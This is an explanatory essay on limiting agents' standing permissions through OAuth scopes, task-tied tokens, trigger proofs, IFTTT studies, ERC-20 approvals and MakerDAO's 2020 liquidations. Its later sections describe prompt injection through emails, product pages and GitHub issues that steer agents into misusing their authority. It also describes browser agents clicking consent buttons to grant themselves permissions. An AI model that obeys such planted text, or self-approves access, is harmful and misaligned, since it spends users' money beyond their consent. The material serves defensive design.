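Limits on total spending have a similar problem when several organizations are involved. Chen and colleagues describe a traveler who limits spending on a trip to 100 units. A flight agent and a hotel agent book through separate companies. Each booking can be valid on its own while the two together exceed the limit, because no standard lets the companies share a running total. The office has three suppliers, and the manager expects to spend $11,700 a year across all of them. If the office set that amount as the yearly cap for each supplier, the agent could spend $35,100.

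An OAuth request also doesn't show which task it is for. In the picnic scenario, Alice asks her assistant on Monday to plan something for Saturday. On Tuesday afternoon, she gets a consent screen for `parks.book` and `calendar.write`. It doesn't mention the picnic, so she may wonder whether the request is genuine, and she can't ask which park it is or whether there is a fee. She has to either let the task fail or approve access with little idea of how it will be used.

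With a standing permission, no such screen appears because the agent already has the scope. Version 03 of the analysis, from August 25, 2026, adds this case as "silent execution within a valid grant". The manager wants silent execution for ordinary orders. It is a failure only for actions the manager would have wanted to see first, especially irreversible ones. Neither a scope nor a common field in the authorization details identifies such actions.

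The first remedy Chen and colleagues list therefore suits standing permissions badly. They want OAuth to move from approval in advance to a "continuous dialogue", in which the agent obtains permissions as its task develops. Alice might welcome that, but a manager who set up automatic ordering to avoid such questions wouldn't. Another of their suggestions fits better. The user approves a budget, such as $100 for picnic supplies within ten miles, and the server checks each later request against it.

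Agents that control a browser can click "Approve" themselves, so a click no longer proves that a person agreed. An agent working in a browser where the manager is signed in to Northside could complete step 2 alone and give itself a standing permission. Chen and colleagues recommend approval methods that an agent can't fake, such as a fingerprint scan or a confirmation on the user's phone.

Many services don't support OAuth. In another scenario, Dana wants an agent on a cloud server to write notes for her without being able to manage her account, but the note-taking service offers only an API key, a fixed secret that works like a password for software. Even a broad OAuth scope would be better than this key, which gives the agent full access to her account for as long as the key works and doesn't let Dana see how the agent uses it.

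### Tying tokens to an approved task

McGuinness proposes tying OAuth tokens to the task, because ordinary tokens can outlast it (the "ghost execution" described earlier). The authorization server would keep a "mission", a lasting record of one approved task, and every token would depend on that record.

Suppose the office buys from all three suppliers through one purchasing service, which has its own authorization server. (If the suppliers ran separate servers, the mission would need a companion draft that covers other organizations.) The agent first submits a description of the task, called the mission intent.

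| Field | In the paper example | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (required) | "Keep the office stocked with plain paper" | The approver reads it, and the server can use it to work out the permissions |
| Resources (required) | The purchasing service | The server can't grant access to anything else |
| Constraints | "No more than $45 a box" | Text that guides the server |
| Proposed authority | Order paper, up to $900 an order | An upper bound on what the server may grant |
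| Success criteria | "The office never runs out" | For display and audit only |
| Expiry (required) | December 31, 2027 | The server issues no tokens after this date |
| Controls | At most 20 token issues | The server keeps count |

None of this gives the agent any authority yet. The server treats the intent as an untrusted proposal and uses it to derive a set of authorization details in the RFC 9396 format. McGuinness calls this set the authority set. For the office, it might contain the action `paper.order` with a maximum amount of $900.

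Each server derives the authority by its own policy. The server may use a language model to turn the goal into permissions, but then the same intent can produce different permissions on different days. Where different vendors' systems have to agree, McGuinness recommends having the agent propose exact permissions, which the server can only narrow. With this method, the same intent under the same version of the policy must always produce the same permissions.

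When the manager is asked to approve, the server has to display the derived permissions in terms a person can understand. Showing only the goal doesn't meet the requirements. "Keep the office stocked with plain paper" sounds harmless whatever permissions the server has derived from it. In the notation used earlier for drift, the goal is a brief statement about I(t), the actions the manager wants, and the authority set is P, the actions the agent may take. The manager consents to P, but someone still has to notice if P doesn't match the goal, for example because it also allows glossy paper.

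On approval, the server creates the mission record and computes two hashes, one of the intent and one of the authority set. A hash is a short string calculated from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different string. If somebody later changes $900 to $9,000 in the record, the stored hash no longer matches. Before hashing, the server adds its own address and a label for the kind of object, so that nobody can pass off one server's record as another's, or an intent as an authority set.

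The hashes are most useful when a copy exists outside the server. Each access token contains the authority hash, so if an operator altered the permissions and recomputed the hash, the new hash wouldn't match the one in old tokens and other services' logs. The basic design doesn't put the intent hash into tokens, so an undisclosed change to the recorded goal would be harder to prove. McGuinness acknowledges that neither hash shows that the permissions fit the goal.

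From then on, the agent gets tokens much as in ordinary OAuth, except that whenever it redeems its code or presents its refresh token, the server issues an access token only if the mission is active. A revoked or expired mission can't become active again. In the draft's examples, access tokens last five minutes, so an agent whose mission has ended soon runs out of usable ones.

A token can grant all or part of the authority set, but nothing outside it. The agent could get a read-only token for comparing prices if the mission includes reading them. If it delegates the comparison to another agent, that agent can get a token only for permissions the mission marks as delegable. No permissions are delegable by default, so permission to order stays with the agent the manager approved.

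### What an active mission doesn't check

McGuinness states that the design controls the issuing of tokens and doesn't judge individual actions. If the paper agent orders on four mornings in a row, the server issues a token each morning because the mission is still active, and the purchasing service receives four orders within the $900 limit. Text on a supplier's product page can't widen the mission, because the authority is fixed at approval, but it can influence how the agent uses that authority, for example by leading it to buy the $45 paper.

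A separate draft describes a layer that would evaluate each consequential action when the agent takes it. McGuinness considers the mission alone sufficient for low-risk work with short-lived tokens and narrow permissions. Whether ordering office paper qualifies depends on how much all the permitted orders can add up to, and the basic draft doesn't limit that total. The maximum amount applies to each action separately, and the cap of 20 applies to how many tokens are issued. The agent can place any number of orders during the five minutes a token lasts, so it could place a hundred orders of $900, totaling $90,000, with a single token. An experimental companion draft adds budgets and the counting they require.

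The $900 limit is also looser than the manager's rule, since it would allow ten boxes at $90. The draft defines five shared kinds of constraint. Price per box isn't one of them, but the purchasing service could define it. A service that follows the draft must refuse a request if the token contains a constraint it can't enforce. But an older service that reads only scopes ignores all the constraints, so the manager may have approved a limit that nothing enforces. McGuinness therefore wants the approval screen to show which limits the system applies.

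A mission can also stay active when it is no longer needed. In the draft's running example, an agent reconciles a company's third-quarter invoices under a mission approved on October 15 that expires on December 31. If the agent finishes on November 1, the mission stays active for another two months unless somebody revokes it, because the server isn't allowed to use the success criteria to withdraw authority. (A companion draft adds a way to mark a mission as complete.) Drift in circumstances, such as an office move, doesn't end a mission either, so the server keeps issuing tokens.

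### How much of this is a standard?

RFC 6749 and RFC 9396 are published IETF standards. The agent-specific documents are individual drafts, which anyone may submit. Version 00 of the mission draft is dated July 6, 2026, and expires on January 7, 2027 unless McGuinness replaces it. Version 03 of the gap analysis expires on February 26, 2027.

A draft carries more weight once the IETF's OAuth working group adopts it. The IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth)* lists the group's documents as of June 2026, including an adopted draft, at version 02, on the expiration of refresh tokens and authorizations. This draft is less ambitious than missions, but it deals directly with how long a standing permission lasts.

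The group is still working out what agents need. A participant in its June 1 meeting said that it had yet to agree on the problem it should solve (IETF, 2026). Another, Pieter Kasselman, distinguished between practical help for existing systems and changes that could take nearly a decade because they require new infrastructure. The group met again several times in the autumn, but Flanagan (2026) cautions in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that the group's discussing a proposal doesn't mean it has accepted it. An office that sets up an ordering agent now should expect to work with scopes and, if its suppliers support them, authorization details.

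### When the task never ends

McGuinness recommends that a mission cover a concrete task, not an agent's whole lifetime. An agent with many tasks should hold separate missions that the user can approve and revoke individually, instead of one broad standing mission that collects authority for unrelated tasks. This limits the damage to one task if an attacker takes over a mission.

The advice is easy to follow for an assistant that orders paper, sorts the mail and books meeting rooms. The assistant gets a separate mission for each job, so the manager can end the paper orders without affecting the mail sorting. The advice is less clear for the paper orders themselves, which have no natural end. If each order counts as a task, the manager has to approve 13 missions a year, and the assistant no longer has standing permission to order paper.

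Keeping the office stocked with paper could also be read as one task, however long it goes on. The draft partly supports this reading. For a task such as reconciling a customer's ledger, where nobody can list the invoices in advance, McGuinness recommends limits that must hold for every invoice, such as the customer it belongs to and a maximum amount. Paper orders fit that pattern. The advice is also mainly against combining unrelated powers in one permission, which a mission for paper alone doesn't do.

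Unlike the ledger task, supplying paper has no end point, so only the expiry date or a person can end that mission. Every mission must have an expiry date, so an endless task becomes a series of missions, each needing a new approval. The draft sets no maximum length, so whoever approves the mission chooses the expiry date, and even one in 2099 would be valid.

A quarterly mission seems a reasonable compromise for the office. It would cover three or four orders, so the manager would approve four times a year instead of thirteen. If the office moved in mid-February, the old permission would lapse at the end of March rather than in December. That helps only if the manager thinks before renewing, and little on the screen may prompt them to. If the permissions are the same as last quarter's, the authority hash is also the same. It will still match after the move because it covers what the agent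 may order, not whether the office has room for it.

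## Can a permission be made to work only when its trigger has really occurred?

An ordinary OAuth token works whether or not its trigger has occurred, so the grantor relies on whoever holds the token to wait for the trigger. For millions of people, the holder is a trigger-action service, which connects a user's accounts at other companies and runs rules across them. IFTTT ("if this then that") and Zapier are popular examples. A typical rule is "if NASA posts a picture on Instagram, save it to my Dropbox".

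IFTTT needs access to both accounts to run that rule. The user approves a consent screen once for each account, and IFTTT stores the tokens on its servers. It watches Instagram for the trigger and calls Dropbox to carry out the action. Dropbox receives a valid token and a picture, but can't check whether NASA posted anything. The user depends on IFTTT to use the token only when the rule fires and to protect it from intruders. IFTTT has more than 30 million users, so a break-in could expose a great many tokens at once.

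### What IFTTT's tokens allowed in 2016

Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled-IFTTT*, measured what an intruder could do with those tokens. In April 2016, IFTTT connected to 297 services, and the team recorded the consent process for 128 of them. At 122, the user had to accept or refuse everything IFTTT requested as a whole. Four let the user choose which data or devices to share, and the other two, Evernote and LinkedIn, let the user choose how long the access would last. For 107 services, the scope was a label such as "ifttt", which gave no indication of what it allowed.

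To find out what IFTTT's tokens could do, the team obtained tokens with the same access and tested 941 functions at 24 services. They sent each request once with a valid token and once with an invalid one. If the error message changed, they could tell whether the valid token had permission, even when the rest of the request was wrong. At 18 of the 24 services, the token gave access to functions that IFTTT didn't need for any trigger or action it offered, an average of 26 functions each. For example, IFTTT had no rule that deleted files from Google Drive, but its token could be used to delete them.

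The figure of 18 out of 24 services isn't an estimate for all 297, because the team chose eight of the most popular services they could test, plus all 16 testable ones that controlled physical devices. They counted a function as unneeded only if it couldn't plausibly serve any trigger or action. Individual users usually gave more unneeded access than the count suggests, because a person with one rule still gave IFTTT access for every rule the service supported.

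These figures are ten years old. Mahadewa, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Privacy Weaknesses from Multi-party Trigger-Action Integration Platforms*, later generated 407 IFTTT rules, each linking a different combination of services, and found 73 cases of overprivileged access. The two rates aren't comparable, because the later study looked for privacy weaknesses and used a different method. But overprivilege clearly persisted.

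### Tying a token to one rule and its trigger

Narrower tokens solve only part of the problem, because an intruder with a token that can only order 20 boxes from Northside can still use it when the shelves are full. Short-lived tokens help only once somebody has noticed the break-in. *Decentralized Action Integrity for Trigger-Action IoT Platforms* (Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues, 2018) proposed tokens that work only with proof that the trigger has occurred.

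Suppose the office has a shelf sensor that counts boxes, and the sensor's maker runs an online service that reports the count. Instead of an agent, the office uses a fixed rule that orders 20 boxes of a particular paper from Northside if the count falls below 10. The manager installs a phone app from a developer other than the trigger-action platform.

1. The manager connects the sensor service and Northside in the app, approving one consent screen for each. Each service gives the app a transfer token, a broad credential that can obtain narrower tokens without another consent screen. Transfer tokens never go to the platform.
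2. The manager picks the trigger from a menu. The app obtains a token from the sensor service that can only subscribe to that trigger. It also gets the service's certificate, which lets others check the service's signatures.
3. The manager picks the action. The app sends Northside the details of the order, the trigger's name, the manager's user ID at the sensor service and the certificate. Northside issues a token for this one rule and stores the details with it.
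4. The app gives both rule-specific tokens to the platform. The phone takes no further part, so the rule runs even when the phone is off.
5. When the count falls below 10, the sensor service sends the platform a signed message with the time, a period of validity, the trigger's name, the count and the manager's user ID.
6. The platform forwards the message to Northside with the rule's token. Northside checks both before it accepts the order.

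Transfer tokens let the app treat the choice of a trigger and an action as consent to that rule. Without them, the manager would face new consent screens for every rule.

Northside's checks protect the office even if an attacker controls the platform.

| Northside checks that | Without the check, the attacker could |
|---|---|
| The token exists | Keep using a rule the manager has deleted |
| The signature matches the sensor service's certificate | Invent a trigger |
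| The message is newer than the last one | Use one trigger twice |
| The message hasn't expired | Save a trigger and use it in a month |
| The trigger's name and the user ID match the rule | Use another customer's empty shelf |
| The action and its details match the rule | Order 2,000 boxes |

Northside requires *t* > *t*′ and now − *t* ≤ *L*, where *t* is the time in the message, *t*′ is the time in the previous message and *L* is the period of validity. (The paper prints the second inequality the wrong way round, which would accept only expired messages.) Fernandes and colleagues expect *L* to be a few hundred milliseconds in practice, which leaves little time for misuse but also little time to retry. If Northside's server is down for a minute, the proof expires, and the platform can't place the order until the sensor service sends another.

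Some services only report a current value when asked, rather than announcing events. A dishonest platform could ask for the count, get a genuine signed message that 40 boxes are left, and order anyway. The app therefore attaches the condition "count below 10" to Northside's token, and Northside checks the signed count against it.

Such a condition can use only the data in the message. The team looked at 24 leading IFTTT services and found no condition that required remembering earlier events. The paper order does require this, because the manager wants "fewer than 10 boxes, and no order already on its way". Without the second part, the rule could order paper four mornings in a row, with a valid proof each time.

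Under this design, an attacker who controls the platform can also stop rules from running, or watch them run and learn when the office buys paper.

### What it cost, and whether anyone adopted it

The checks would slow the system too little to matter for an order of paper. In tests, they added less than 15 milliseconds to each run. Throughput fell by 2.5%, from 96.5 requests a second to 94.0, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of either figure.

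No major platform appears to have adopted the design. In its current description of its security, IFTTT says that it holds an access token for a connected service, and mentions neither rule-specific tokens nor proofs of triggers. Adoption would mainly require changes to the online services at both ends, since the prototype ran through Zapier, which passed the signed messages along without any change to its own system. The sensor's maker must sign its reports and Northside must check them, although the researchers' software library reduced that to one extra line of code per protected function. The researchers called this a "clean slate" design.

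One likely reason is that one company would do the work and another would benefit. Northside would have to rewrite its ordering service to protect its customers from a break-in at IFTTT. Researchers have continued to build on the idea. For example, *Data Privacy in Trigger-Action Systems* (2020) reuses the trusted phone app in a platform that works on encrypted data.

### A genuine report of something false

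The signature proves that the sensor service sent the report, but not that the shelf is nearly empty. If the sensor sticks at 9 and the platform reads it every hour, each reading is new, correctly signed and below 10. Northside then receives 24 valid orders in a day, and at $45 a box the office owes $21,600.

The office could make the rule fire only when the count drops from 10 to 9. A stuck sensor would then cause at most one order, because the count never drops again. But a sensor that flickers between 9 and 10 would still cause many orders. A cap on total spending would limit the loss from any fault. *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposed protocol for people, organizations and AI agents, includes such a cap in the check on each action. The system sets aside part of the remaining budget before it issues a single-use credential, so two orders that arrive together can't both spend the last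 $900.

False triggers also happen in practice. Cobb, Surbatovich and colleagues (2020), in *How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?*, report that one user's door at home unlocked while the user was at Disneyland. The user had just turned on a phone's location setting, and the phone sent its first reading before it had determined its location. IFTTT therefore registered the user as being at home.

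*Ruledger* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2021) points out that the 2018 design doesn't stop an attacker from faking an event at its source. In the Ruledger system, devices and services record events and actions in a shared ledger, and an action goes ahead only if the records behind it are consistent. This check catches an event that an attacker has invented without the matching records. It would probably not catch the stuck sensor, because the sensor really did report 9 and all the records would agree. A prototype built on IFTTT increased delay by about 12.5%.

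Catching that fault requires a second source of information. Fan and colleagues describe an earlier system, Peeves, that compares an event with data from other sensors, but they consider it unsuitable for rules that must act at once. An order for paper can wait, so the office could compare the count with its delivery records. If the count is 9 boxes the day after 20 arrived, somebody should look at the shelf before the rule orders more.

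### Rules that set off other rules

A trigger that has really occurred can still have been caused by another rule. *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite* (Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways this happens. One rule's action can be the event that triggers another rule, or it can change something physical, such as the temperature, that another rule monitors. *Charting the Attack Surface of Trigger-Action IoT Platforms* (Wang, Datta and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of the physical kind. One rule turns on the heater at a voice command, and another opens the windows when the temperature passes 30°C. Although each rule is sensible alone, together they let a voice command open the windows.

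The office could create a worse pair of rules. One adds an item to the restocking list whenever an order confirmation arrives by email, so that the office remembers to replace what it uses. The other orders anything added to the list. The first order of paper produces a confirmation, which puts paper back on the list, which produces another order, and the cycle repeats. Every trigger in the loop has really occurred, so a signed proof would pass every time.

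Wang and colleagues built software to find such loops, along with duplicated actions and rules that bypass another rule's conditions. They had no data on which rules people actually use together, so they used the installation counts of 315,393 published rules to assemble plausible sets. At least one harmful interaction was possible in 66% of the sets.

### How many rules are risky?

Surbatovich and colleagues studied single rules as well as chains. They labeled the triggers and actions in 19,323 different rules that users had published on IFTTT, according to who could cause each one and who could find out about it. A rule was potentially unsafe if it let less trusted people control something or passed private information to a wider audience. One such rule sets the user's phone wallpaper to the most popular photo on a Reddit forum, which lets strangers choose the wallpaper. By this test, 49.9%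 of the rules were potentially unsafe, or 37.0% when counting only rules that failed under every label that could apply.

Cobb, Surbatovich and colleagues then examined 743 rules from 28 real users. An updated version of the same automated analysis flagged 57% of them. The team also read the titles users had given their rules and asked some users who could see the files involved. With that context, only about 3% of all the rules could plausibly leak something harmful, and between 8% and 9% posed a serious risk of letting someone else control something.

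Most of the flagged rules were harmless. Of the rules an outsider might trigger, 64% only added a line to a log or sent the user a notification. The automated analysis also treated cloud folders as possibly shared, but every participant asked about one kept it private.

The later study is better evidence of actual harm, because the labels show only what could go wrong under some arrangement of accounts and devices. But it had only 28 participants, 27 of them men, and all came from online forums for home-automation enthusiasts. People who had serious problems with home automation may have left those forums. Four participants described harms or malfunctions. These came from faulty services and mistakes in setting up rules, and none was the kind the labels were designed to find. One participant had so many rules that he couldn't tell which one had made an unwanted Facebook post.

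The rates were also low in large part because of what the rules did. About half of all the rules only logged something or notified the user, and many others controlled a light or another device with few settings. A false trigger does little damage in those cases. It could do much more with a rule that spends $900, or with an AI agent, which can do far more than switch a device on or off.

### When the trigger is also text that a model reads

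An ordinary rule uses the data that comes with a trigger to fill in a blank. If an email contains the sentence "order 2,000 boxes", a fixed rule might copy the sentence into a log, but it won't act on it. A language model reads the email to decide what to do next, so it may treat the sentence as an instruction. Prompt injection means trying to change a model's behavior by placing text where the model will read it.

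Many automation platforms now combine triggers and agents. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes how established workflow platforms have added building blocks that call agents, for example to draft replies to customers' emails. An event or a schedule typically starts these workflows, which then run unattended. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) examines 6,003 public workflows that use language models on one such platform, n8n. In n8n, the component that starts a workflow also supplies its first data, so a single message can both start the agent and serve as its input.

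Proof that a trigger occurred doesn't protect against hostile instructions inside it. If a customer sends an email containing such instructions, the email has really arrived. Any signature on it would be valid, and protection against tampering would keep the hostile text intact on its way to the model.

Northside's last check, on the action and its details, also becomes weaker when an agent picks the paper and the price. With a fixed rule, Northside can compare the order with the one the manager chose. An agent that makes these choices needs a token that covers a range of orders, and hostile text can steer the agent to any order in that range.

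Requiring proof that the trigger occurred blocks forged triggers, which matters when agents react to email. Cobb and colleagues note that an attacker could easily send a message that looks just like one from the user's own weather-alert rule.

*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) examines this problem on GitHub, where a software project can have an agent start work when, for example, somebody reports a bug. On a public project, a stranger can both fire the trigger and write the text the agent reads. The study distinguishes two ways this can cause harm. The agent may take the text as an instruction and misuse its own tools. Even an agent without dangerous tools can cause damage if a later step in the workflow relies on its answer and acts on it with greater privileges.

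The study's detection tool counts checks that the workflow itself enforces before the agent runs, such as a list of permitted senders, a label only trusted people can apply, or approval by a project maintainer. It does not count a sentence telling the model to ignore injected instructions, because that sentence is part of the same text the attacker is trying to influence.

The office could apply the same idea by letting only its shelf sensor start the paper agent. That keeps strangers from starting the agent, but the agent still reads the suppliers' product pages once it is running, and a permitted sender can pass on hostile text without knowing it. The office could also limit the trigger message to a count from 0 to 100, so that it can't carry hostile text. An agent that sorts mail can't work this way because it has to read the mail.

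Limits that the supplier enforces contain the damage best, because they don't depend on anyone recognizing the attack. Suppose an agent reads hostile text and tries to buy the most expensive paper it can. If Northside refuses any order above 20 boxes or $45 a box, the office overpays by at most $340 per order, compared with plain paper at $28 a box. With an ordinary scope, the same text could lead to the $90,000 order described earlier. A limit on the total across orders is also necessary, because otherwise the attacker can repeat the $340 loss.

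Some recent proposals would require evidence for every action, not only for the trigger. In *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026), an agent proposes a change, and independent evaluators must approve a recorded proof before the system grants narrow authority to make it. This leaves the agent with hardly any standing permission. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Fernández-Fernández, 2026) offers a proof of concept for cryptographic evidence that a request complies with a policy. Requiring such evidence would stop the order for 2,000 boxes if the policy forbids it. But an order for 20 boxes at $45 complies with the manager's policy, so its evidence would be valid even if a sentence planted by a supplier had prompted the agent to place it.

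## What happens when a smart contract enforces a permission exactly as written?

A limit in an OAuth grant protects the office only if Northside checks it. A blockchain can enforce a payment limit without relying on the seller to check it. The blockchain stores a smart contract's code publicly, and normally nobody can change the code afterward. When somebody sends the contract a request, the network's computers all run the same code and must agree on the result.

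A hijacked agent can't use persuasion to get around a limit in the smart contract's code. But the contract will also make a payment the owner never wanted if the permission allows it.

### What an approval allows

On Ethereum, the largest programmable blockchain, people hold tokens as well as the network's own currency, ether. One such token, USDC, is worth about a dollar. Vogelsteller and Buterin (2015), in *ERC-20*, set out the functions that such tokens share. Two of them create and use a standing permission, and in simplified form they work like this:

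```
approve(spender, amount)            # the owner calls this
    allowance[owner][spender] = amount

transferFrom(owner, recipient, amount)   # the spender calls this
    stop if amount > allowance[owner][spender]
    stop if amount > balance[owner]
    subtract amount from the allowance and the owner's balance
    add amount to the recipient's balance
```

After the owner calls `approve` once, the spender (a person or another contract) can call `transferFrom` repeatedly, without further consent, until the allowance runs out. The spender chooses the recipient, and the approval has no field for an expiry date or a purpose. Unlike the paper permission, which limited each order but not the total, an approval limits almost nothing except the total.

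*Approve Once, Regret Forever* (Ruaro, Gritti and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Alice allows a lending service to transfer up to 100 of her tokens but offers to lend only 10. Bob borrows the 10, which leaves an allowance of 90. Eve then finds a function in the lending service that forwards any instruction to any other contract without checking who sent it. She uses it to make the service transfer 90 of Alice's tokens to her. The token contract makes the transfer because it is within the service's allowance. The service's own records show that Alice offered only 10, but the token contract does not check them.

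The lending service is a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. If Alice had approved 10 tokens, Bob's loan would have used up the allowance and Eve would have got nothing.

To withdraw an approval, the owner calls `approve` again with an amount of zero, which overwrites the old amount. The call goes to the token contract, so it works even if the lending service has shut down, though the owner pays a network fee. Reducing an allowance from 100 to 50 is riskier, because a spender who notices the pending change can spend the 100 before it takes effect and then spend the new 50. Vogelsteller and Buterin therefore recommend that wallets set the allowance to zero before setting a new amount, which gives the owner a chance to see what the spender has already taken.

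### Why most approvals had no limit

Every approval costs a fee, so approving the exact amount each time is expensive and tedious. Applications avoid this by requesting an unlimited approval, usually the largest number the field can hold. In *Penny Wise and Pound Foolish*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) found 25.4 million approvals on Ethereum up to July 2021, of which 60% were unlimited. Another 23% were for amounts so large that they were effectively unlimited. Only 1.8% set the allowance to zero, and some of those may have been made to prepare for a new amount.

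The owners had little choice about how much to approve. All 22 applications that Wang and colleagues examined requested unlimited approval by default. Only two of the applications and three of nine wallets let users change the amount. Two other applications, Curve and Yearn, displayed the amount the user meant to spend but prepared an unlimited approval.

An unlimited approval covers whatever the owner holds now or receives later. In 2020, an application called UniCat attracted deposits of UNI tokens by advertising high returns, then used a hidden function to steal more than $140,000 worth. People who had deposited only some of their UNI could lose the rest too, because the approval covered all of it.

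Wang and colleagues also checked whether people approved only what they spent, or withdrew an unlimited approval once they had finished. Only 2,475 of 1,496,886 sequences of approvals and payments (0.2%) met either condition. The test is strict, since somebody who approves 100 tokens and spends 99 fails it, and it covered only ten combinations of application and token. But near misses can't explain much of the result, because people usually made a single approval and then one or more payments, and over 99% of the approvals in those sequences were unlimited.

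### How often an approved contract has a flaw

A broad approval does no harm while the approved contract is sound and its operators are honest. Ruaro and colleagues checked all 424,676 accounts that had received an ERC-20 approval by March 2024, nearly all of them contracts, for an opening like Eve's. They flagged 32,582 as potentially vulnerable.

Most of those were probably safe from a direct attack. In 14,053, an access check kept outsiders away from the dangerous function, and in another 14,441 the attack didn't work under real conditions. The team's software confirmed 410 as exploitable by building working attacks and running them on a private copy of the blockchain. That is about one approved account in a thousand, and likely an undercount. The researchers examined 50 of the 117 strongest remaining warnings by hand and built working attacks for 19 more.

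Even a low rate can be costly, because one popular contract can hold approvals from many people. Ruaro and colleagues count at least 22 incidents since 2020 in which attackers used this flaw, with total losses of more than $65 million. The token contracts worked as written each time, and the fault was in another contract that the token owners had approved and probably couldn't have checked.

### A contract doesn't wake itself

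A smart contract runs only when called, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in their account of Ethereum in *Who Swept My ETH?* People often describe these contracts as self-executing, which wrongly suggests that they watch for a condition and act when it occurs. If a contract allows a payment "when the stock is below 10", somebody still has to send a transaction and pay the fee when the stock reaches 9. The stock count also has to be on the blockchain, because the contract can't read data from outside it.

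A trigger can therefore fail, however the permission is worded, if the information arrives late or the programs meant to respond are unable to. Both happened at MakerDAO in March 2020.

### MakerDAO's liquidations of March 2020

MakerDAO is a lending system on Ethereum. A borrower locked ether in a "vault" and received Dai, a token meant to be worth a dollar. Opening a vault also gave the system standing permission to auction the ether if its value fell below 150% of the debt. The proceeds would go toward the debt and a 13% penalty, and the borrower would get back whatever remained.

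If a vault holds 10 ether against a debt of 920 Dai, the collateral is worth 180% of the debt when ether is at $166. At $136 it is worth 148%, so the system may sell it. An auction at market prices would cover the debt and a penalty of about $120, and return about $320 worth of ether to the owner.

On March 12, ether fell by more than 40%. People rushed to move their money, network fees jumped and transactions stalled, including updates to MakerDAO's price feed. The recorded price stayed at $166 while the market fell well below it, then dropped to $136 in one step. Many vaults became eligible for sale at once.

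The system relied on bots called keepers to bid. MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020) puts the number of active keepers at about four. One had technical trouble, one ran out of Dai, and two began bidding almost nothing. An auction closed if ten minutes passed without a rival bid. MakerDAO's *Episode 77* (2020), the notes of that day's governance call, records someone being told that zero was a valid bid, though strictly the smallest possible bid was a billionth of a billionth of a Dai. In the example, the owner would have received nothing instead of $320, and the system would still have been short 920 Dai.

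MakerDAO's own account reports about 1,200 liquidated vaults, 4,447 auctions and a shortfall of about 5.4 million Dai. The system covered most of the shortfall by creating and selling 20,980 of its MKR tokens. The account doesn't give the borrowers' losses. CoinDesk's *For DeFi's Sake, Maker Should Take Blame for Black Thursday Losses*, an opinion piece, cites an outside research team's count of 1,462 sales at a 100% discount, which cost borrowers $8.325 million. Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?* also puts the losses at over $8 million, but it uses a chart from the same team, so the two figures may not be independent.

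MakerDAO found too little evidence to say whether anyone had attacked the system, but the rules could produce this result without an attack. They allowed collateral to be sold when it fell below 150% of the debt, bids to be near zero, and auctions to close after ten minutes. Borrowers had accepted those rules but expected to lose 13%. One participant in the call objected that the risk was "framed as 13% and not all of it". No one could step in that day because every rule change had to wait 24 hours. The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* (2020) reported the decision on the borrowers' losses in September.

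MKR holders could vote to change some of the rules. According to CoinDesk, borrowers demanded to know why governance had cut the minimum bidding time from three days to ten minutes. After the crash, MakerDAO made the auctions longer. A later redesign, which ChainSecurity audited, also limits how much collateral the system can be liquidating at one time.

Some borrowers had set up a second standing permission to protect themselves from the first. DeFi Saver ran a service that automatically repaid part of a user's debt when the collateral fell below a chosen level, typically 170% to 175%. The vault in the example never triggered a repayment because a single price update took it from 180% to 148%. The service had to take ether out of the vault before repaying the debt, and it couldn't do that below 150%. The same update put 80 of the service's 280 positions at risk of missing repayment in this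 way.

The new price was public for an hour before it took effect, and DeFi Saver warned its users about it on Twitter. But its contracts could read only the current price. The company repaid some debts by hand, and it estimates that about 20 positions were liquidated. It called this limit a design choice, because the system used only blockchain data so that users wouldn't have to trust the company. Afterward it planned to let itself feed in the coming price when an update would push someone into liquidation. Users would have to trust the company somewhat more in exchange for a better result.

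### Narrower keys for agents

Plain approvals are still one way agents get authority to spend, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent payments. Newer wallets offer narrower permissions by using a smart account, which has its own code and can check conditions before it pays. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes how the account's owner can give an agent a "session key" that works only within set limits, such as 100 USDC a day, a list of permitted destinations and an end date. Someone who steals the key gets only what those limits allow, and the owner can revoke it without moving the money to a new account.

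Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, offers a recurring allowance that can be used for agent payments, among other things. According to its *Spend Permissions*, the owner names a spender, a token, an amount and a period, and the contract blocks any spending above that amount until the next period begins. MetaMask, a popular wallet, has a similar feature. According to its *Advanced Permissions (ERC-7715)*, an application or AI agent can request, for example, 10 USDC a day for a month, and the user sees the terms in readable form before agreeing.

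A recurring allowance would close the most expensive gap in the paper permission. Suppose the office pays its suppliers in USDC and allows the agent $900 every 28 days. Over 13 periods that comes to $11,700, the yearly figure the manager had in mind. An agent that tries to pay for paper on four mornings in a row can pay only once, or twice if a new period starts in between. Because all the money leaves one account, the limit covers all three suppliers together, which separate OAuth grants couldn't do.

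| Part of the permission | ERC-20 approval | Recurring allowance | Delegation with several limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the money | Anyone the spender chooses | Anyone the spender chooses to pay | A fixed address, if the owner sets one |
| Limit on the total | One sum, often unlimited | $900 every 28 days | A sum, or a sum per period |
| Period of validity | Until used up or withdrawn | Start and end dates | Start and end dates, if the owner sets them |
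| Contract and function | Transfers of one token | Transfers of one token | Any that the owner lists |
| Boxes, prices, deliveries | Not expressed | Not expressed | Not expressed |

The delegations in the last column come from related proposals for Ethereum. A delegation starts with full power over the account, which the owner narrows with conditions on amount, period, time, contract or function. *ERC-7715*, a draft Ethereum Improvement Proposal, standardizes how an application requests such permissions from a wallet, including ones it can use while the user is offline. The draft includes an expiry rule and functions for listing and revoking permissions. It also lets the application specify that the user may not adjust the terms, much as Cloudflare lets developers decide which scopes are optional.

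A limit is useful only if someone sets it sensibly. In Coinbase's *Create spend permission*, the sample end date is the largest number that fits in the field, which is about nine million years away. A developer who copies the example gets a working limit on each period but a permission that in practice never expires.

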